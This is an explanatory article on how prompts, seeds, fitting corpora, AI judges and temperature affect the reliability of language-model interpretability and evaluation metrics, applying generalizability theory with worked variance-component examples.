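# Estimating the reliability of interpretability and evaluation metrics across prompts, seeds and corpora

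## The metrics and the choices that move them

Researchers use two broad kinds of metric for language models. Evaluation metrics measure behaviour, for example by the share of exam questions a model answers correctly. Interpretability metrics come from examining the calculations inside a model to understand what it has learned. Both depend on the model, but also on choices the researcher could have made differently, such as the wording of a prompt, the text used to prepare a tool, the random seed that starts a procedure, and the judge who marks the answers. If another reasonable choice would have changed the result, the result partly reflects that choice.

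In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK. They read the model's internal state partway through its calculation using a lens, a tool that turns an unfinished calculation into a ranking of words. From the same internal state, a lens fitted on English text ranked "London" first, while a lens of the same design fitted on Chinese text ranked 伦敦, the Chinese word for London, first. Researchers have used such readings as evidence of the language in which a model does its intermediate work, but in this example the reading depended on the language of the fitting text. In a second model, refitting the lens on other text in the same language rarely changed the top word.

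### How a lens produces a ranking

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Anthropic's Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 English characters (Anthropic, *Glossary*). The vocabulary is the list of tokens a model can use. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and revises it in a series of steps called layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared memory for all the layers. An activation is the set of values at one point in the calculation, such as the residual stream after layer 26. The model multiplies the final activation by the unembedding, a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the scores determine how likely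 each token is to come next.

The simplest lens, the logit lens, skips the remaining layers and applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate activation. This works poorly in early layers, where the model encodes information differently. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced and which produced the two readings of London, corrects for this difference. For each text in a collection called the fitting corpus, the researcher calculates how a small change in the intermediate activation would alter the activation at the final layer. The researcher averages these effects into a single matrix *J*, and the lens multiplies the intermediate activation by *J* before applying the unembedding. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts, and He and colleagues averaged over 100 texts per language in their main comparison. The language of the corpus affects the reading through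 this average.

A word's rank is its position in the ranked list, the term *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses for the scores sorted from highest to lowest. The rank also depends on which tokens the researcher scores. A word that ranks fortieth across a whole vocabulary may well rank first in a vocabulary subset, a sample of a few thousand tokens scored to save time.

### The other metrics

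Benchmark accuracy is the proportion of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. Open-ended questions have no answer key, so researchers often use a second language model, called an AI judge, to grade the answers. The judge might label each answer safe or unsafe, or rate it from 1 to 5. The resulting score depends on the judge as well as on the model being tested.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of a text from a model's activations alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's popularity to studies that tested whether grammatical categories or sentence length could be recovered from a given layer. Probe accuracy is the share of correct predictions on texts outside the training set. This accuracy is hard to interpret because the model may represent the property, or the probe may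 have learned to compute it from other information in the activations. A sufficiently flexible probe can recover anything computable from the input. *Excess Separability* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that accuracy can be interpreted only by comparison with a declared control, such as the same probe trained on random labels.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. Its faithfulness is the portion of the behaviour that remains when the researcher leaves the circuit running and disables everything else. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the formula

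faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing)),

where *m* measures the behaviour, usually as the gap between the scores of two rival answers, and "nothing" is the model with every component disabled. One of their tasks is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Suppose that the whole model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John", the disabled model scores them equally, and the circuit alone puts "Mary" 3 points ahead. Faithfulness is then 0.75. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the behaviour and 1 that it matches the whole model; it can exceed 1 if the discarded parts were working against the right answer.

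Calculating that fraction requires choosing how to disable a component and what "faithfulness" should measure. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) disables a component by setting it to its average over a dataset, whereas Mueller and colleagues give it the value it would have had on an altered prompt. They also point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different aims, finding the components that help performance and finding all those that affect it, including harmful ones. They propose a separate metric for each aim.

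Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features, ideally ones that a person can name. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) defines explained variance as the fraction of the variation in the original activations that the rewritten version preserves. A perfect copy scores 1, and a copy that always returns the average activation scores 0. The explanation score measures whether the features mean anything, which explained variance does not. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it, and an AI judge then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of these predictions that are correct. The score is therefore subject to the problems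 of AI judges as well as those of SAEs.

### Variance, standard error and confidence interval

Suppose a model answers 320 of 400 questions correctly. If each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0, the mean score is 0.8. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from the mean, which is 0.16. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 0.4, and expresses the spread in the original units.

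The standard error is how far the mean, here 0.8, would typically move if the researcher drew another 400 questions from the same source. For independent questions, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, which here is 0.4/20, or 0.02. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) gives this formula for a simple benchmark average. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the mean, from about 0.76 to 0.84. If researchers repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of these intervals should contain the true value. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

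A standard deviation estimated from only a few repetitions is itself uncertain, so the margin has to be wider. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs, five times on one unchanged SAE. The explanation score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin calculated that two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by 0.016, about four standard deviations, for a researcher to distinguish the difference from noise at the 95% level.

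### Four things called "seed"

A seed is the starting number from which a computer generates a fixed sequence of seemingly random numbers. A paper that reports results "over three seeds" may have varied any of four things.

The training seed sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varies these separately, with five small models for each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss (the model's prediction error) was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, the combined figure would have been about 0.0105, so either source alone seems enough to trigger most of the instability, though five runs give only a rough estimate. Variation between seeds can exceed the error that papers usually report. In *Thinking in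 a Low-Resource Language* (2026), retraining with only the seed changed moved scores roughly twice as much as the sampling error implied by a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

A second seed affects how the tool is fitted to a fixed model. It sets the initial weights of an SAE or selects the texts used to fit a lens. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each and found that, on several metrics, a different variant scored best under each seed.

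The sampling seed affects the text a model generates, because the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

Finally, a seed can determine which questions, prompts or held-out problems the researcher scores. It is easy to confuse this seed with a training seed, because a single number often controls both. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), seeds 42 and 456 happened to select the same held-out problems, and the scores differed by 1.5 points, which is training noise. Seed 123 selected other problems, and the difference was 11.0 points. Quoting the spread over "three seeds" would mix three training runs with only two test sets and understate the variation.

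### What temperature zero leaves in place

Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the sampling seed should have no effect. In practice, identical requests still produce different text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 1,000 requests to a large Qwen model at temperature zero, with the same prompt about Richard Feynman, produced 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because the software changed the order in which it added numbers depending on the server's load, meaning how many requests it was processing together. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order affects the last digits. With the order fixed,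 all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly.

Whether this variation between runs affects a score depends on the task. Atil and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight tasks under supposedly deterministic settings and saw accuracy vary by up to 15%. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), a model wrote between 6 and 11 versions of the same program at temperature zero, and every version was correct.

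Even perfect determinism would not remove the uncertainty in the model's own probabilities. A model with a 60% chance of choosing the right answer on every true/false question scores about 60% under ordinary sampling and 100% at temperature zero. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites Miller's warning that lowering the temperature can replace visible randomness with bias, or with larger differences between questions that repeated runs cannot average away.

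### Reliability, bias and validity

*Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, uses the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Reliability is the repeatability of its readings, which is perfect here. Bias is the constant two-degree error, which averaging more readings doesn't remove. Validity is whether a measurement supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Subtracting two degrees from the reading gives the right temperature, but the thermometer is still a poor test for malaria.

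The two lenses show that a consistent measurement may not be valid. A fitted lens returns the same ranking every time it is applied to the same stored activation, because its arithmetic is fixed. But if a researcher assumed that the model calculates in the language of the top word, they would always conclude "English" from one lens and "Chinese" from the other, and at least one conclusion would be false. Chanin found a similar fault in targeted probe perturbation, a metric meant to reward SAEs whose features affect one concept without affecting others. At one setting, repeated scores for the same SAE had a mean of 0.345 and a standard deviation of only 0.010, but scores fell as SAEs trained, as though training made them worse.

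### Why more test items do not help with a choice made once

Errors from individual test items tend to cancel in the average, since some questions happen to suit a model and others do not. When there is only one judge or one fitting corpus, the error from that choice affects every item's score in the same way, so averaging over items does not reduce it.

The 400 questions in the earlier example gave a standard error of 2 percentage points. If an AI judge marks the answers, and switching judges typically shifts the average by 3 points, there is a second source of error. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total error is about 3.6 points. Using 40,000 questions would cut the error from items to 0.2 points, but the total would still be just above 3. Averaging the marks of three judges on the original 400 questions would reduce the total error to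 about 2.6 points, if the judges' errors are independent.

The extra questions also do harm if the researcher reports a naive standard error, which includes only variation between test items or repeated runs within a single configuration. In this example, the naive 95% interval contains the true value about 72% of the time with 400 questions and about 10% of the time with 40,000, because the interval narrows while the judge's 3-point error remains. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in simulations. For ratings of political ideology, naive 95% intervals contained the true value only 49% of the time.

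The wording of prompts can change a metric, as the choice of judge can. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied a score for how well a model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. The method subtracts the average activation on prompts framed as ordinary use from the average on prompts framed as tests, then checks how well the resulting direction separates new examples. Noël wrapped identical task text in 36 pairs of framings. Across four sizes of the model Qwen2.5, one pair gave a correlation of +0.94 between score and model size. Another, which differed only in its wording for ordinary use, gave −0.82. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how dependably the scores distinguish the models, the usual design with one pair of framings reached 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise that only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. The exact figures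 may not carry over to other studies, because the study covered only four models and one author designed all the framings, but the difference between the two remedies is very large.

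## Deciding what a result should generalise to

Adding framings would make Noël's scores more dependable for a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about framings in general, but not for one who will only ever use one pair. The first step in a reliability study is therefore to write down the claim, what the scores should distinguish, and the conditions under which the claim should hold.

A benchmark score can estimate a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or on the larger set of questions like them. NIST calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, the confidence intervals were wider for generalised accuracy because they included the uncertainty from the selection of questions. A difference between two models may therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalised accuracy.

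### From one error term to several

Psychologists developed the tools for this problem while studying exams. Classical test theory, the older approach, writes an observed score as

*X* = *T* + *E*,

where *T* is the person's true score and *E* is error. A lenient marker, an unlucky choice of essay question and a bad night's sleep all go into *E*, and the theory has no way to separate them.

*Theory of Generalizability* (Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser, 1963) redefined reliability as how well one can generalise from an observation to a universe of possible observations. *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) covers the case in which two aspects of the measuring procedure vary. The three of them and Harinder Nanda presented the full theory in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Most researchers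 date generalizability theory from that book, according to *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020), although the research behind it was done in the 1960s and some of the ideas arguably go back to the 1920s. Robert Brennan later wrote the textbook that most recent applications to AI cite.

The new theory splits *E* into parts. In a teaching module, Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, imagines a writing test in which every person answers every essay prompt and every rater marks every answer. The variance in single scores divides into these variance components:

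| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Persons | 0.25 |
| Prompts (some are harder) | 0.06 |
| Raters (some are stricter) | 0.02 |
| Persons × prompts | 0.15 |
| Persons × raters | 0.04 |
| Prompts × raters | 0.00 |
| Everything else | 0.12 |

The rows with a multiplication sign are interactions. The persons × prompts component is large because different prompts put people in a different order.

Suppose the test averages each person's marks over three prompts and two raters. A hard prompt lowers everyone's score equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The error that does affect it is 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09. The generalizability coefficient is the variance between people divided by the sum of that variance and this error, which is 0.25/0.34, or 0.74. For claims about the level of a score, such as whether someone has passed, differences in prompt difficulty and rater strictness also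 count as error. Including them gives the dependability coefficient, 0.68.

The standard formula from classical theory predicts that doubling the number of prompts to six would give a reliability of 0.85, but Brennan gets 0.82. The formula halves all of *E*, but extra prompts don't reduce the part that comes from the two raters disagreeing over which people write well.

### What the scores should tell apart

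The object of measurement is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish. In an exam it is the students, and in AI research it may be models, interpretability methods or the features of a sparse autoencoder. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the prompt or the judge. The universe of generalisation is the full set of conditions that the claim covers. An object's average over that universe is its universe score, which replaces the true score. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, quote the 1972 book's description of the universe as a set of observations, "any of which would have yielded a usable basis for the decision".

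The purpose of the analysis, not the data, determines which factor is the object. Suppose 20 models answer 400 questions. Someone choosing a model treats the models as the object and the questions as a facet. A benchmark designer who wants to separate hard questions from easy ones can reverse these roles using the same 8,000 answers. Shavelson and Webb credit this principle of symmetry to Cardinet, Tourneur and Allal, who noticed that psychologists nearly always treat people as the object out of habit.

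The object of measurement determines which errors matter. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) argues that earlier applications to AI judges, including Messing's, treated the test item as the object and so measured the quality of the grading. Anand treats the AI system as the object instead. The important error is then the interaction between systems and judges, where one judge prefers system A and another prefers system B. Adding test items does not reduce this error.

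### Random and fixed facets

A facet is random if its levels are treated as a sample from a larger set to which the result should extend, and fixed if the claim is only about the levels used. In Brennan's example, one investigator wants to know how well people write and treats the three essay prompts as a sample of possible prompts. Another wants to know only how well they write on these three. From the same data, the first gets a coefficient of 0.74 and the second gets 0.88, because the persons × prompts component counts as error for the first but as part of what the test measures for the second. The second investigator's result doesn't support conclusions about other prompts.

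The same trade-off appears when language models act as raters. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated ratings of 120 requests written by learners of English, using four wordings of the instructions and three models. The coefficient was 0.93 with the models as a random facet and 0.98 with the models fixed. Kishore accepts the higher figure only for claims about how these three models would rate the requests, not for claims about capable models in general.

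Fixing a facet is sometimes an accurate description of the test. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), raters and writing tasks are random, but the two task types are fixed because every version of the exam contains both. But a researcher cannot fix every facet, because each repetition would then take place under identical conditions and the error would be zero by definition, which Brennan calls nonsensical.

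Studies often use one judge or one fitting corpus without deciding whether it is fixed or random. Brennan calls this "the problem of one", as NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* explains. Researchers cannot estimate a facet's variance from a single level, so the calculation omits it and the reported reliability is biased. They can add levels or limit the claim to the level used.

### One claim about a lens, read two ways

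Suppose a researcher gives a model 400 prompts like "The official language of the country where the Colosseum stands is". The model plausibly has to work out "Italy" before answering "Italian". The researcher fits a Jacobian lens on news articles, applies it at a middle layer, and counts a success when the intermediate word, here "Italy", is among the lens's top ten. The success rate is 71%, and the researcher writes, "This lens finds the intermediate concept."

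On the narrow reading, "this lens" means the matrix *J* computed from those news articles. The corpus is fixed and the prompts are random, so the standard error of about 2.3 percentage points reflects only the sampling of prompts. This is the right reading for a team that will keep using the same matrix to inspect the same model.

On the broad reading, "this lens" is the method, fitted on any ordinary corpus. The news corpus is one draw from a larger set, and the researcher has to refit the lens on other corpora to learn how much the choice of corpus matters. If lenses fitted on an encyclopedia, novels, forum posts and film subtitles succeed on 64%, 52%, 68% and 60% of the prompts, the average over all five corpora is 63%, with a standard deviation between corpora of 7.4 points. The standard error of that average is about 4 points, mostly from variation between corpora. If the researcher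 had used only the news corpus and reported 71% as the method's success rate, the standard error would have been nearly 8 points instead of 2.3.

The researcher also has to say what "ordinary" means. As with the two readings of London, a lens fitted on Chinese text might fail here merely because the researcher was looking for "Italy" in English. Pooling that failure with the difference between news and novels would be misleading. A better claim would cover any ordinary English corpus, treating the language as fixed and the corpus as random.

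If the claim compares two fitted lenses, the methods are the object of measurement. A corpus that lowers both success rates by ten points does not affect the comparison, but a corpus that changes which lens scores higher does.

### Crossed and nested facets

Two facets are crossed when every level of one occurs with every level of the other, as when three judges each mark all 400 answers. A facet is nested when each of its levels occurs within only one level of another, as when each article belongs to only one news corpus. If each judge marked a different batch of answers, a researcher could not tell whether a low average came from a strict judge or a weak batch. Brennan therefore recommends crossing everything in the study that estimates the variance components. A researcher can use crossed data to predict the error of a nested design, but cannot generally do the reverse.

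In the table below, a prompt is a test item, a paraphrase is a rewording of one item, and a template is a layout or instruction that can go around any item.

| Facet | What its levels stand for | Usually random or fixed? | Nested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Other items of the same kind | Random; fixed for a claim about one benchmark | Topic or task type |
| Paraphrases | Other wordings of the same task | Random, given a rule for what counts | The prompt they reword |
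| Templates | Other layouts and instructions | Fixed when comparing named formats; otherwise random | Usually nothing; crossed with prompts |
| Fitting corpora | Other collections of ordinary text | Random for a claim about a method; fixed for one fitted tool | Language or genre |
| Texts within a corpus | Other draws from that corpus | Random | The corpus |
| Training seeds | Other runs of the same training recipe | Random | The model or tool design |
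| Vocabulary subsets | Other samples of tokens | Random if sampled; fixed if hand-picked | The model's vocabulary |
| Judges | Other judges the researcher would accept | Disputed | Usually nothing; crossed with answers |
| Temperature | No obvious population | Fixed | Nothing; repeated runs are nested in it |

Training seeds are easy to misclassify because different designs reuse the same seed numbers. Two sparse autoencoders of different designs that were both trained with seed 42 have no more in common than two trained with different seeds, unless they share starting weights or data order.

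### Are the conditions a sample of anything?

Hardly anyone draws prompts, corpora or judges at random from a list. Shavelson and Webb report that Jane Loevinger objected to the theory in 1965, when it was new. She argued that test writers choose items by expert judgement, and that a population must be something one could in principle catalogue. Since nobody could catalogue all possible test items, she concluded that every facet is fixed.

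Shavelson and Webb answer with the statistician Bruno de Finetti's idea of exchangeability. A facet can count as random if the conditions in the study could be exchanged for unobserved ones without changing what the researcher expects to see. Calling a facet random is then a judgement about similarity that the researcher has to defend. This seems more useful than Loevinger's position, which would rule out any estimate of how a result carries over to new prompts. But the answer then depends heavily on which conditions the researcher includes.

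In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, four prompt variants gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and the prompt-related components made up 2.7% of the variance in the estimated average. A fifth variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many replies to be cut off. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance to 70%. Messing excluded the variant under a rule that variants must keep the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring mode. The exclusion is reasonable, but the 2.7% therefore applies only to prompts that pass the rule, not to the full range people might write.

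Ten paraphrases from one language model are a sample of what that model writes when asked for rewordings, and they may be much more alike than the wordings ten researchers would choose. Kishore warns that near-identical paraphrases hide variance, and that a paraphrase that adds a marking criterion is a different instrument. Kishore recommends fixing the marking scheme, varying only features that should be irrelevant, and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent. The experts can catch a changed task, but they can't show that the paraphrases are varied enough. To test that, a researcher could collect wordings from several people or published studies and check whether scores vary more across them than across the model's paraphrases. Without such a check, the variance component applies only to paraphrases from that model and that request.

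Mixing different kinds of prompt also makes the prompt variance component hard to interpret. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. Their ten prompts included a plain request, a creative persona, a worked example and a version with spelling mistakes. When all ten were treated as levels of one random facet, prompts explained 36% of the variance in originality. This shows that prompts can matter a great deal, but it is hard to say what population of prompts would contain personas and spelling mistakes in these proportions, and we can't use the figure to predict the effect of a minor rewording.

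Researchers who want to know which prompt to use have good reason to treat prompts as fixed, because a variance component measures how much scores vary across prompts but doesn't identify which prompts score higher. *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (2025) estimates a separate effect for each prompt in a recommendation task, with users, models and metrics as random facets. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) does the same for the formatting of questions about images, and finds that labelling the options with capital letters instead of lowercase raised accuracy by 6 percentage points.

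Messing and Anand disagree about which judges a result should generalise to. Messing treats judges as fixed, because researchers usually choose them deliberately. But Messing's 95% confidence intervals also allow for new judges, which makes them too wide when the target is the fixed panel. In simulations, they contained that target's true value 99–100% of the time. Anand treats judges as a sample and calculates the highest generalizability coefficient that one judge could reach with unlimited questions. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, this limit was 0.600 with all nine judges in the panel and 0.798 with only the six current models. The other three were a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one, and a copy of an existing judge reached through a different provider. Few people would use the weak judge, so generalising to judges like the six current models seems closer to the claim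 most researchers want to make.

### Temperature as a sample or a choice

Messing compares temperature to the dose of a drug. A doctor who has tested 10 mg and 50 mg wants to know the effect of each, and would learn little from the variance across doses. Temperature also has uneven effects, so results at two settings may poorly predict results at a third. Haase and colleagues kept each provider's default settings because users encounter a model and its defaults as one product. Their design measures each model together with its defaults, including temperature, so a difference between two models may be partly due to their defaults.

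An evaluator could arguably treat temperature as a random facet if the claim covers a product's users and the evaluator has records of the temperatures those users choose. Few evaluations have such records, so it is usually safer to treat temperature as fixed and report each setting separately.

Repeated runs of a model at a given temperature do give random draws of text, but only under one prompt. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulates a judge that always gives the same mark to the same answer under the same instructions. Repeating the request would suggest perfect reliability, but the dependability coefficient averaged 0.865 when the simulation crossed 210 answers with three wordings of the instructions.

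### Showing every defensible choice

For fixed facets, Messing recommends reporting how the result changes with the choice, and cites Steegen and colleagues (2016) on multiverse analysis. A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of choices and shows all the results. Three templates, four corpora and two judges would give 24 combinations. "Sensitivity analysis" is the more general term, and often means varying one choice at a time.

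Reporting the result for each option separately works better than estimating a variance component when the options are few and different in kind. For example, circuit tests disable a model component by replacing its output with either an average value or one from an altered prompt. These two methods are not a sample from a larger set, and a variance computed from their two results adds no information beyond the results themselves.

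A multiverse also shows whether a conclusion holds when the analysis choices change. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gave an AI judge several versions of its instructions, all intended to be equivalent. Across these versions, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and a Qwen model from first to fourth when the judge graded factual answers, but the order of the models never changed when it graded conversations from MT-Bench. Plotting the rankings shows which models change places and makes selective reporting harder. Messing cites a study by Baumann and colleagues (2025) in which deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the sign of 68% of statistically significant effects.

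The drawback is that the spread depends on which options the researcher includes. Adding options can widen it, even if the differences are all noise, but can never narrow it, and one poor option can account for most of it. The spread also can't be used to calculate a standard error for an untried corpus or to work out how many corpora would be enough. Those calculations require treating corpus as a random facet and estimating its variance.

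Many studies need both random and fixed facets. A researcher might treat prompts and corpora as random, estimate their variance components separately for each way of disabling a circuit, and report the results side by side. For fixed facets, Shavelson and Webb similarly suggest reporting each condition separately as well as the average, so that readers can use whichever fits their decision. Their example is a study that averaged observations of teachers over reading and mathematics lessons. Teachers behave quite differently in the two subjects, so the average may have distorted what the observers saw, although a head teacher might still want it.

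## Estimating how much each source of variation contributes

To estimate the variance of a random facet, a researcher needs scores from several of its levels. The invented table below gives the success rates, in per cent, of three kinds of lens, each fitted on the same four English corpora and scored on the same prompts. The kinds of lens are the object of measurement, and the corpora are a random facet.

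| Method | Corpus 1 | Corpus 2 | Corpus 3 | Corpus 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 48 | 57 | 51 | 54 |
| B | 63 | 57 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 69 | 63 | 69 | 63 | 66 |
| Average | 64 | 56 | 62 | 58 | 60 |

### A model of a single score

The simplest model treats each score as a sum:

*Y*(*m*, *c*) = μ + *M*(*m*) + *C*(*c*) + *R*(*m*, *c*)

*Y*(*m*, *c*) is the score of method *m* on corpus *c*, and μ is the overall average. *M*(*m*) is how far the method's average lies above or below μ, *C*(*c*) is how much the corpus raises or lowers every method's score, and *R*(*m*, *c*) is the remainder. For example, if the overall average is 60, method A is 6 points below it and corpus 1 is 4 points above it, the first three terms give 60 − 6 + 4 = 58. Method A scored 60 on corpus 1, so the remainder is +2.

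The model assumes that *M*, *C* and *R* vary independently around zero. Their variances, written σ²(*M*), σ²(*C*) and σ²(*R*), are the variance components.

### From mean squares to components

The variance of the three method averages, 54, 60 and 66, is 36, which slightly overestimates σ²(*M*). The corpus effects cancel because every method was tested on the same four corpora, but each method average also includes the average of four remainders. The expected variance between the method averages is therefore σ²(*M*) + σ²(*R*)/4.

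Analysis of variance removes the excess. It starts by calculating a mean square for each source of variation, which is a sum of squared deviations divided by the number of deviations that are free to vary (the degrees of freedom). The three method deviations must add up to zero, so only two are free. Each method average summarises four scores, so the calculation counts its squared deviation four times:

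- Methods: 4 × [(−6)² + 0² + 6²] / 2 = 144
- Corpora: 3 × [4² + (−4)² + 2² + (−2)²] / 3 = 40
- Remainder: 24 / 6 = 4

The twelve remainders are 2, −2, 1 and −1 for A; −1, 1, −2 and 2 for B; and −1, 1, 1 and −1 for C. Their squares sum to 24, and they have (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 degrees of freedom.

Stanford AIMS Lab gives the expected value of each mean square for a table of this kind. With three methods and four corpora, they are:

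- Methods: σ²(*R*) + 4σ²(*M*)
- Corpora: σ²(*R*) + 3σ²(*C*)
- Remainder: σ²(*R*)

Setting the observed values equal to the expected ones gives σ²(*R*) = 4, σ²(*M*) = (144 − 4)/4 = 35 and σ²(*C*) = (40 − 4)/3 = 12. The standard deviations are about 5.9 points for methods, 3.5 for corpora and 2 for the remainders.

### Why the two coefficients differ

If a future study fits each method on one corpus, the generalizability coefficient is 35/(35 + 4) = 0.90 and the dependability coefficient is 35/(35 + 12 + 4) = 0.69. The corpus component appears only in the dependability coefficient, because a corpus that is hard for every method doesn't change their order. But a researcher reporting A's success rate would get 60% from corpus 1 and 48% from corpus 2.

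Comparisons between papers can go wrong in the same way. If one paper fitted A on corpus 1 and another fitted B on corpus 2, A would appear to win by 60 to 57, even though B beats A on every corpus in the table. Kishore therefore recommends the dependability coefficient for comparing studies that used different prompts, and the same reasoning applies to corpora.

Both coefficients also depend on which methods the researcher compares. If the three averages were 58, 60 and 62, with the same corpus effects and remainders, the method component would fall from 35 to 3 and the generalizability coefficient from 0.90 to 0.43. The measurement would be just as precise, but the methods would be harder to tell apart. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about leaderboards for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. When the leading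 models perform almost equally well, reliability is low however good the benchmark is. Researchers should therefore report the components as well as the coefficients.

### Adding prompts

The table hides one facet, because all twelve scores come from the same prompts. If A does unusually badly on those prompts in particular, that counts as part of A's method effect. To separate the two, the researcher keeps the score for each prompt and fits a larger model:

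*Y*(*m*, *c*, *p*) = μ + *M* + *C* + *P* + *MC* + *MP* + *CP* + *R*

Each letter stands for an effect, and a pair of letters stands for an interaction.

| Term | Meaning | Error when ranking methods? | Error when reporting a level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M* | Some methods succeed more often | No, this is the signal | No, this is the signal |
| *C* | Some corpora produce better lenses of every kind | No | Yes |
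| *P* | Some prompts are easier for every lens | No | Yes |
| *MC* | Some methods gain more than others from a given corpus | Yes | Yes |
| *MP* | Some methods do better than others on a given prompt | Yes | Yes |
| *CP* | Some corpora help more with a given prompt | No | Yes |
| *R* | Everything else | Yes | Yes |

*Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, by Huebner, Skar and Huang, lists these seven components for any design with two crossed facets. Its data are 6,704 marks from two raters who each scored 419 pupils' texts on eight scales.

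The components again come from mean squares, but with more subtraction. For *n* corpora and *k* prompts, the expected mean square for methods is

σ²(*R*) + *k*σ²(*MC*) + *n*σ²(*MP*) + *nk*σ²(*M*).

The mean square for *MC* has the expected value σ²(*R*) + *k*σ²(*MC*), and the one for *MP* has σ²(*R*) + *n*σ²(*MP*). Subtracting both from the mean square for methods removes σ²(*R*) twice, so the researcher adds it back once:

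σ²(*M*) = [MS(*M*) − MS(*MC*) − MS(*MP*) + MS(*R*)] / *nk*

If the researcher treats the corpora as fixed, σ²(*MC*)/*n* moves from the error to the signal. Huebner and colleagues also describe the alternative of fitting a separate model for each level of the fixed facet and estimating how strongly the objects' scores correlate across levels.

### Interaction and noise

The remainder of 4 in the worked example could have two causes. Some methods may suit particular corpora, which is an interaction, or the scores may vary for no lasting reason, which is noise. No calculation can separate the two, because the table has only one score for each combination of method and corpus. Stanford AIMS Lab compares this to deciding from one correct answer whether a model can reliably answer a question or got it right by chance.

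Repeating each measurement separates the interaction from the noise. Refitting a lens on the same texts would return the same matrix, so a useful repeat needs fresh texts from the same corpus. Differences between repeats within a cell can only be noise. With two fits per cell, the mean square within cells estimates the noise variance, and the mean square for the interaction estimates the noise variance plus twice the interaction variance. If those mean squares were 3 and 5, the estimated noise variance would be 3 and the estimated interaction variance would be (5 − 3)/2 = 1.

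Separating noise from the interaction matters because they need different remedies. Averaging four fits on one corpus would reduce an error variance of 4 to 1.75 if noise accounts for 3 of the 4, but only to 3.25 if the interaction does. Kishore's simulated ratings had five runs for each combination of learner's response, prompt wording and model, so the analysis could separate a three-way interaction of 0.072 from run-to-run variation of 0.108. With one run per combination, it would have given only their sum, about 0.18.

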